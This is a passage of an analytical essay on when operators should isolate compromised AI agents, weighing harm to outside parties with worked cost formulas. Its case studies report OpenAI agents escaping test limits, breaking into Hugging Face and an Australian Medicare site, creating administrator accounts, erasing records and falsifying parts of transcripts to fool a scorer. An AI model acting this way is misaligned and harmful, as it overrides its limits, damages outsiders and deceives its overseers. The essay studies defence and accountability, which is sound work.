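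Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, in the week of 13 July, and its staff and AI tools stopped it on the company's systems, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a statement on 21 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI that played no part in the break-in. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

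OpenAI began isolating its agents too late to stop anything at Hugging Face. Isolation was still useful inside OpenAI, where the agents had regained administrator access. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and started rebuilding the affected systems. OpenAI reported that all workloads on the main family of models were shut down by 23 July, but it found another saved version in light use and stopped it on 29 July.

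### What restoration took

Hugging Face had to do its own repairs. It closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, hired forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which passed some of the work to people unconnected with OpenAI's tests.

Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered code from the test across the servers, and it closely resembled a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. Where staff could not tell whether they had found test code or a rootkit, they rebuilt the system. Much of the cost of an intrusion can therefore come from uncertainty about what the intruder did, and an operator would struggle to predict that cost from its own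 records.

Those records may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The falsification they saw was all small in scale and aimed at the scorer, not investigators. But an operator relies on the same kind of transcript to tell outsiders what its agents took from those outsiders.

OpenAI identified four accounts on four other services that the agents entered during the incident, using credentials exposed on the internet. The agents used one account as a relay and staging area and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. OpenAI has not seen evidence of wider damage to those services. The agents also exploited an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

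### The Australian Medicare portal

In the second case, the harm was less visible and the victim found out much later. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Again, no outside attacker was involved. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not reveal the breach until September.

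A team at the security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining public traces of OpenAI agents' activity between March and September. According to *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), the agents had apparently been set to research public health and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation. When they had trouble getting the data, they used outside services to get around the limits of their test environment. The team found that agents had entered staging environments (test versions of websites) and probed the sites of other organisations, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic.

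Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data using public information alone. This is weak evidence that anything sensitive leaked, because OpenAI and the Australian government hold records that the team did not see. But it shows how hard it can be for an outsider to establish that no sensitive data leaked.

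The delay makes that even harder, because a website that keeps its access logs for 60 days will have deleted June's entries by September. Network cost models measure detection delay up to the operator's first defensive action. An outside victim has a separate delay, which ends only when it detects the harm itself or somebody tells it. At Hugging Face, that took a few days, because the company had its own detection system. In the Medicare case, isolating the agent in September would have done nothing about what it had reached in June.

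Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show further delays in Canberra after the notice to the government.

### Tokens stolen from the Drift chat agent

In August 2025, outside attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chat agent owned by Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to answer questions from potential customers, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used tokens, which are strings of characters that let software act in an account without a password.

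The attackers stole the tokens from Drift's cloud systems and used them to log in to Salesforce directly. They copied large numbers of records and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and estimated that they could have affected more than 700 organisations.

The attackers never needed to deceive Drift's model or keep control of its servers. Shutting those servers down on 8 August would have cut off customers' chat service without stopping the theft, because the stolen tokens worked from anywhere. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which stopped attackers from using them against any customer.

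Revocation could not retrieve the stolen records or disable the passwords and keys in them. Each affected company had to search its stolen data and replace any credentials it found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its access tokens in the data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Salesloft also took Drift offline in early September while it worked on security, so customers lost the service anyway.

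For the retailer, the equivalent would be an attacker who copies the key the agent uses to access the courier's website. The attacker can use that key whether the retailer keeps the agent running or shuts it down, so the retailer should ask the courier to revoke it immediately either way.

### Ordinary intrusions also harm outsiders

A network defender could object that none of this is special to AI agents. The malware NotPetya began in June 2017 with a malicious update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to companies around the world. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Very little of that damage fell on the firm that made the software. The shipping company Maersk lost as much as $300 million and had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

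Some network cost models, including ADEPTS and the dependency model by Kheir and colleagues, also count losses of confidentiality. On this view, the cost-impact model omits losses that other network models already partly cover.

The main reply is that acting on outside systems is part of an agent's normal job. NotPetya had to take over each new machine before damaging it, using a Windows flaw or stolen passwords. The retailer's agent can pay a fraudster through a payment tool that works as designed, without compromising the bank's computers. An attack graph that follows a compromise from host to host would show no further spread, even though the retailer is losing money.

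The cases support this reply only in part:

| Case | How the harm reached outsiders | Did it require a further software flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Malware copied itself to their machines | Often, though stolen passwords also worked |
| Hugging Face | Agents used exposed credentials, then broke into servers | Yes |
| Drift | Attackers used stolen tokens to read Salesforce records | No |
| The retailer's refunds | The agent uses its payment tool | No |

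The Hugging Face incident looks the most like a conventional intrusion. The agents exploited one flaw after another, and a network attack graph could represent most of those steps. The Drift incident fits the reply better, but much conventional software also holds Salesforce tokens, and an attacker could misuse those in the same way. A compromised mail server can also send fraudulent messages without a further exploit, because sending messages is its purpose.

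Agents therefore differ from ordinary business programs mostly in degree. An ordinary program usually has a few fixed ways to act on outside systems, while an agent may have dozens, including email, payments, web forms and code repositories. An attacker who gets text in front of the model may be able to redirect any of them. With more connections, a larger share of the possible loss falls outside the agent's hosts, and isolating those hosts recovers less once the agent has acted.

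An operator could extend the network models to cover these losses, but would have difficulty finding the numbers to put in. The retailer could add its customers, the bank and the courier to the graph in the dependency model by Kheir and colleagues. It knows what its own support service is worth per hour, but not what the courier's systems depend on or how much work the courier would need to do to trust its records again. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that leftover test code would cause another company to rebuild so many of its servers.

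### What victims get from current guidance

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is partly right, because the US agencies wrote their October practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents. An organisation in Hugging Face's position needs different help. It needs to know quickly which accounts, files and credentials the agent reached, and it may have no contract with the operator entitling it to ask.

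Victims can also have trouble using commercial AI models to investigate an attack. Safeguards on leading models blocked Hugging Face's requests for analysis because they contained real attack commands. The attacking agents, by contrast, had run with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams, which may prevent the same problem next time, but only for participating organisations.

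Some guidance does address potential victims. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem recommends planting fake credentials that trigger an alert when an agent uses them. Current agents struggle to tell these from real ones. It also recommends using AI to analyse logs quickly, as Red Sky Alliance describes. These measures can shorten the victim's detection delay, but the victim has to pay for protection against somebody else's agent.

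The Australian government plans to put more of the duty on developers by making reporting of AI breaches mandatory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". A reporting deadline would be most useful for copied credentials, which a victim can cancel as soon as it learns they were copied. It would help less with disclosed data, because even a prompt warning cannot retrieve the copies.

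OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes clearer rules on who decides to pause a system, isolate it or approve its return to service. The rules will also cover notifying affected parties "where appropriate", so OpenAI will judge when to tell outsiders about a loss that perhaps only they can limit.

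## The decision rule once outside losses are counted

An operator can add outside loss to the comparison with one extra term, and that term can reverse the answer. The rule below is a simplified illustration with made-up figures. It uses five quantities:

- u is the value of the service per hour.
- a is the share of that value lost while the agent is isolated.
- b is the share lost while the compromised agent keeps running.
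- w is the outside loss per hour while it keeps running.
- T is the number of hours engineers need to restore a clean agent.

Suppose that direct costs, such as engineers' time, are the same either way, and that isolation stops all further outside loss. Then:

cost of isolating = a × u × T

cost of keeping it running = (b × u + w) × T

T cancels, as the six hours did in the first retailer's case, so the rule is:

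isolate when w > (a − b) × u

The right-hand side is the value of the extra service that isolation interrupts each hour. For the larger retailer, restoration takes six hours and u is $10,000, the combined hourly value of order answers and refunds in the tool-dependency example. Staff can do 20% of the agent's work, so a is 0.8. The attack slows the agent a little, so b is 0.1. The threshold is then (0.8 − 0.1) × $10,000, or $7,000 an hour.

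| Outside loss per hour | Cost of isolating | Cost of keeping it running | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $48,000 | $6,000 | Keep running |
| $2,000 | $48,000 | $18,000 | Keep running |
| $7,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | Equal |
| $10,000 | $48,000 | $66,000 | Isolate |

The first row corresponds to the network model, in which Soikkeli and colleagues count only the organisation's own service loss and the costs of its actions. When w is zero, isolating has the lower cost only if it interrupts less service than the attack does.

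As with any response, the rule counts only losses that isolation can still prevent, but w has to include losses to everyone the agent's actions affect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places forty orders under the influence of one vendor's web page before anyone checks. Each order affects the vendor, a rival supplier and the manufacturer that pays, and a safety-critical item could also put workers at risk. The book multiplies the probability of failure by the exposure, the agent's authority and how far the error spreads, then sums the results across all parties.

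Incident responders already consider similar factors. The 2012 edition of the NIST incident guide lists criteria for choosing a containment strategy but doesn't combine them into a formula. The criteria include potential damage, the availability of services to outside parties, and whether containment is partial or full.

### When the outside loss grows

The restoration time cancels only if the hourly losses are constant. Suppose w starts at $2,000 but grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 per hour, perhaps because the compromise is spreading between agents. It then doubles about every 83 minutes, and the cost of keeping the agent running is:

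b × u × T + 2,000 × (e^(0.5 × T) − 1) / 0.5

Keeping the agent running for six hours costs about $82,300, compared with $48,000 for isolating it. The starting value of w is well below the threshold, so a retailer that looked only at the first hour would make the wrong choice. If restoration took less than about 4.3 hours, keeping the agent running would be cheaper.

The growth rate is also hard to estimate, and the decision depends heavily on it. At 0.3 per hour instead of 0.5, keeping the agent running for six hours costs about $39,700, which is less than the cost of isolating it.

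The retailer could also keep the agent running and isolate it later. In this example, w reaches $7,000 after about two and a half hours. Isolating the agent then brings the total to about $40,500, which is $7,500 less than isolating it immediately. Hammar and others developed sequential models to find thresholds of this kind. But if w grows at 1.0 per hour and the retailer still waits two and a half hours, the total is about $53,000. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the retailer can measure outside loss as it happens, and the Medicare case shows how long such loss can go unnoticed.

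### When isolating the host stops only part of the loss

Isolation may leave some outside loss running, for example if the attacker has copied the agent's keys. Let q be the share of outside loss that isolation stops. The comparison becomes:

cost of isolating = (a × u + (1 − q) × w) × T

isolate when q × w > (a − b) × u

If isolating the host stops only half of an outside loss of $10,000 an hour, isolating costs $78,000 and keeping the agent running costs $66,000. The threshold for isolating doubles to $14,000 an hour because the retailer gives up the same amount of service but prevents only half of the outside loss.

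This doesn't mean that the retailer should leave the agent alone. It should also cut the agent's authority, by revoking its keys and cancelling any jobs it has scheduled on other systems. The agent is already offline, so cutting its authority may cost little extra service. The same calculation can compare narrower actions too:

| Action | Service lost | Outside loss stopped | Total cost at w = $2,000 | Total cost at w = $10,000 |
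|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 10% | None | $18,000 | $66,000 |
| Isolate the host only | 80% | 50% | $54,000 | $78,000 |
| Isolate the host and revoke its authority | 80% | 100% | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Block the payment tool | 40% | 90% | $25,200 | $30,000 |

When the outside loss is $10,000 an hour, blocking the payment tool is by far the cheapest option. This assumes that 90% of the outside loss comes through the tool. If the share is below 60%, isolating the host and revoking its authority is cheaper. An operator who doesn't yet know what the attacker is doing has little basis for assuming 90%.

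Containment can also cause damage. NIST describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and may overwrite or encrypt the hard drive if disconnection makes that contact fail. If isolation triggered $20,000 of such damage, the third option in the table would cost $68,000, slightly more than keeping the agent running at w = $10,000. A recent backup outside the agent's reach would remove most of that extra cost.

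### Who bears the outside loss

So far, the rule adds up losses to everyone. An operator deciding for itself may count only the part it expects to pay. If that share is s, the operator isolates when:

s × w > (a − b) × u

Suppose the retailer bears 20% of an outside loss of $10,000 an hour:

| | Retailer's cost | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Keep running | $18,000 | $48,000 | $66,000 |

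Keeping the agent running saves the retailer $30,000 but raises the total cost by $18,000. The retailer's threshold is $35,000 an hour, five times the $7,000 threshold for the total cost. Between those two thresholds, a retailer that correctly minimises its own costs will choose the option with the higher total cost.

Economists have long made the same argument about security spending. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report, counts detection, repair, lost customers and legal liability among a company's private costs. The company doesn't bear the full losses of its supply-chain partners, so it tends to invest too little. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also describes this underinvestment as potentially rational for the company. A game-theoretic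 model can leave out losses to outsiders too. In the agent security game by Lanier and colleagues, the defender loses value when its own workloads are corrupted, so harm to anyone outside the network doesn't affect its best strategy.

The Maryland report adds that a company can't directly verify the savings from security, because a successful investment prevents the breach it would need to measure. Containment decisions have the same problem. If the retailer isolates its agent, managers can see the $48,000 of lost service but not the bad payments that isolation prevented. Staff may therefore find it easier to defend keeping the agent running.

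#### Liability

Legal liability can raise s by making the operator pay for harm to others. The 2012 NIST guide warned that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly lets a compromise continue and the attacker uses the system to attack others. That warning would apply to an operator who followed the cost-impact model and deliberately left an attack running. The matching passage in the guide's 2025 replacement still warns about delay but omits the sentence about liability.

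*Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses two legal routes for recovering money from companies that develop AI applications. Under product liability, a developer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court may make a company give up profits gained unjustly at others' expense. Unjust enrichment could be useful here if courts extended it to operators, because they would not have to estimate the full outside loss. The retailer preserves $42,000 of service by keeping its agent running for six hours. If it expected to lose all of that gain, it would have no financial reason to delay isolation. However, *Agents of Chaos* notes that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents.

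Victims also need evidence that connects their loss to the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that any liability rule depends on a record linking an agent's decisions to its actions. Without such a record, s could stay low even under a strict law.

#### Insurance

Insurance can make isolation more or less attractive to the retailer, depending on what the policy covers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes first-party cover, for damage to the policyholder's own operations, from cover for legal liability to others. If a liability policy paid the retailer's whole 20% share, the retailer's cost of keeping the agent running would fall from $18,000 to $6,000, giving it even less reason to isolate the agent. First-party cover for lost service could instead make isolation the cheaper choice for the retailer, if it paid more than 62.5% of the service loss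 from isolation.

Insurers can reduce the first problem by attaching conditions, such as requiring the operator to revoke an agent's credentials within ten minutes of confirming a compromise. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes lower premiums for systems with certain safeguards and warns that insurance alone risks moral hazard, where insured companies take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that moral hazard is typically greater for liability cover than for first-party cover, and that regulation through insurance can extend only as far as liability does. If the law doesn't make the retailer pay for a courier's wasted work, the retailer's liability insurer has no reason to prevent it.

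According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most agent risk falls under existing insurance policies that don't mention it or include it in the premium. The paper cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their policyholders' AI risk management adequate, while only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

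Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a control rule with almost the same form as the one above. The insurer or operator should intervene when the expected reduction in insurance claims is at least as large as the added cost of control. On 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, controls based on the agents' actions cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The researchers assigned dollar losses using their own documented rules, because there is no history of settled claims for AI agents yet.

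Claims can also be much smaller than losses. In their model, the insurer subtracts a deductible from each loss and pays no more than a set limit. Suppose the retailer's policy has a $50,000 deductible. At w = $10,000, the outside loss over six hours is $60,000, so the claim is at most $10,000. Isolating the agent would avoid that claim but cost $42,000 in extra lost service. A rule based on claims would therefore keep the agent running, even though isolation has the lower total cost.

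### Rare, very large losses

An hourly average may hide a small chance of a disaster. Suppose the only outside loss is a possible $50 million theft, with probability p in each hour. Then w is p × $50 million, and the retailer should isolate when:

p > $7,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.00014 per hour

That is about one chance in 1,200 over the six hours. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability from experience with compromised agents. If no disaster occurs in n hours of observation, the data rule out hourly probabilities above about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that p was below the threshold, the retailer would have to watch compromised agents run for about 21,400 hours, or nearly two and a half years, without a disaster. Even those observations would be a poor guide if attackers changed their methods.

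Expert judgement doesn't solve the problem if the experts disagree widely. If their estimates of p range from 0.00001 to 0.001, the outside loss is between $500 and $50,000 an hour. Under the rule, the agent should keep running if the loss is $500 an hour but be isolated if it is $50,000.

A company's size also limits how much of the loss from a disaster it counts. If losing $5 million would bankrupt the retailer, it has little financial reason to treat a $50 million theft differently from a $5 million one. Its own threshold for p is then ten times higher, at 0.0014. A $5 million limit on an insurance policy has a similar effect on the insurer.

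Insurers usually manage rare losses by pooling many customers, but pooling works badly when one flaw affects all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update costs every customer $1 million, and otherwise each loses $1,000. Each customer's expected loss is about $11,000. The standard deviation of the average loss stays at about $99,000 however many customers join the pool. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support for such losses.

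#### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. Abraham Wald's maximin rule for such cases is to choose the option with the best worst case. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the extra loss from an option compared with the best choice in hindsight.

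The two can disagree. Suppose the retailer knows only that w is either $2,000 or $10,000, and that isolation would stop all of it:

| | Cost if w is $2,000 | Cost if w is $10,000 | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | $48,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 |
| Keep running | $18,000 | $66,000 | $66,000 | $18,000 |

The maximin rule recommends isolating, while minimax regret recommends keeping the agent running. If a $50 million theft is also possible, both recommend isolating.

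A worst-case rule is hard to apply because the operator has to decide which disasters to include. Almost any agent with an internet connection could be imagined causing a terrible outcome, so the rule would isolate every suspect agent, however cheap or useful. The rule is more helpful when the operator can link the worst case to something the agent is specifically authorized to do. For example, the operator would count the loss of all the money in the company's main bank account for an agent with access to that account, but not for one whose only tool looks up shop opening hours.

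A less extreme method gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Xu and colleagues set insurance premiums partly by the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If p is 0.0001 per hour, the expected theft loss over six hours is $30,000, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $600,000. Adding 10% of the $600,000 raises the retailer's cost of keeping the agent running from $36,000 to $96,000, which makes isolation the better choice. The extra weight cuts the threshold for p by two-thirds, to about 0.00005, but the retailer still has to estimate p.

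### Adding outside parties to the graph

A defender of the network model could reply that the model only needs a larger dependency graph that includes the courier's deliveries as another final service. If those deliveries are worth $5,000 an hour and the attack disrupts 40% of them, including them would add $2,000 an hour to w.

That works for outages at outside companies if one definition changes. Soikkeli and colleagues measure a service's value to the organisation that runs the network, so the courier's deliveries count only as far as they matter to the retailer. The graph would need to use the value to whoever loses the service.

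The larger graph would still need separate values for stolen or altered data and a way to handle the loop between a retailer and a courier that rely on each other's updates. The retailer would also have to get the courier's figures before an incident, because there would be little time to collect them during one.

### Limiting what an agent can do in an hour

Limits on spending and on the rate of actions make much of the estimation unnecessary. Suppose the payment company caps the agent's refunds at $5,000 an hour, and the customer database returns at most 20 records an hour to the agent. If each disclosed record costs outsiders $50, w can't exceed $6,000 an hour through these two routes. That is below the threshold, so keeping the agent running for six hours costs at most $42,000, whatever the attacker does within the limits.

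As with a block on a tool, systems outside the agent should enforce the limits. The limits should apply to the account or key rather than to the agent's software, so that they still work if an attacker copies the key. Limits on individual agents can fail if the compromise spreads. Ten compromised agents could together pay out $50,000 an hour unless the retailer also limits their combined spending.

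Limits cost money even when there is no attack, since a busy day may bring more than $5,000 of legitimate refunds in an hour. They also offer less protection against actions that do great harm even if taken only once. A limit of 20 emails an hour would still allow the agent to send a password to an attacker. The $50 million theft becomes impossible only if every route to it is limited or requires separate approval.

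### Isolating by default

An operator could instead isolate a compromised agent automatically and require staff to justify returning it to service. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson et al., 2025) suggests considering automatic containment for some incidents, for example by halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs separately from others). It also recommends letting staff choose containment actions manually.

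Internet providers offer a precedent for cutting someone off mainly to protect others. A home device infected with malware may keep working for its owner while it attacks strangers. Some providers quarantine the owners of such devices in a "walled garden", which restricts their internet access until they deal with the infection. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,736 quarantines at a medium-sized provider in 2017. Customers could release themselves the first two times, and about two-thirds did. Of these, 71% had cleaned up the infection during the first quarantine.

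This suggests that a default quarantine can work even when people can easily end it. It also means 29% of the customers who released themselves had not cleaned up their infection at the first attempt. For an AI agent, a canary test before release would be safer than relying on the operator's word. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* calls quarantine with notification a best practice and tests it on Mirai, malware that infects household devices. Noroozian agrees in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantine works, but calls it costly and hard to scale.

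The provider decides when to start the quarantine, so the customer who would lose service can't delay it. A cloud or payment company could similarly decide when to quarantine an agent. NIST suggests authorising such third parties to contain certain incidents automatically. But a payment company doesn't bear the retailer's loss of service, so it may isolate an agent too readily.

False alarms are the main cost of isolating by default. If an alert has a 10% chance of being correct, the expected cost of keeping the agent running is 0.1 × ($1,000 + w) an hour, while isolating costs $8,000, so isolating is worthwhile only if w would exceed $79,000 an hour in a real attack. If the chance is two in three, the threshold falls to $11,000. Automatic isolation therefore suits confirmed compromises and reliable alerts. For weaker alerts, the retailer could pause payments for a few minutes while someone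 checks.

### Where keeping the agent running is right

A read-only agent can often stay in service. In the pricing model by Xu and colleagues, a read-only action can't produce an insurable loss, because the model multiplies each action's risk by its irreversibility. This result doesn't extend to all outside losses, since an agent that only reads files can still disclose them in its replies, and nobody can reverse a disclosure. Leaving the agent in service is safe if it sees only public information, such as opening hours, and its wrong answers would do little harm.

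A stronger case is a service whose interruption would hurt people outside the company. So far, the rule has counted only the operator's losses from an outage. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption from the most damaging cyberattack in history spread from the companies directly hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

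If every dollar of lost service costs outsiders another m dollars, the rule becomes:

isolate when w > (a − b) × u × (1 + m)

With m = 3, the threshold rises from $7,000 to $28,000 an hour. At w = $10,000, isolating the agent costs $192,000 in total and keeping it running costs $84,000. A fourfold effect is probably too high for a retailer's support desk, since most customers can wait a few hours. It could be too low for an agent that helps dispatch ambulances, since people may die because of an outage.

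Even then, the operator can often remove the agent's most dangerous powers and leave the essential ones. The dispatch agent may need to suggest which ambulance to send, but it doesn't need to email patient records or change its own software. A better fallback also lowers the cost of isolation. If trained dispatchers could do 70% of the agent's work instead of 20%, a would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and the threshold with m = 3 would fall from $28,000 to $8,000 an hour.
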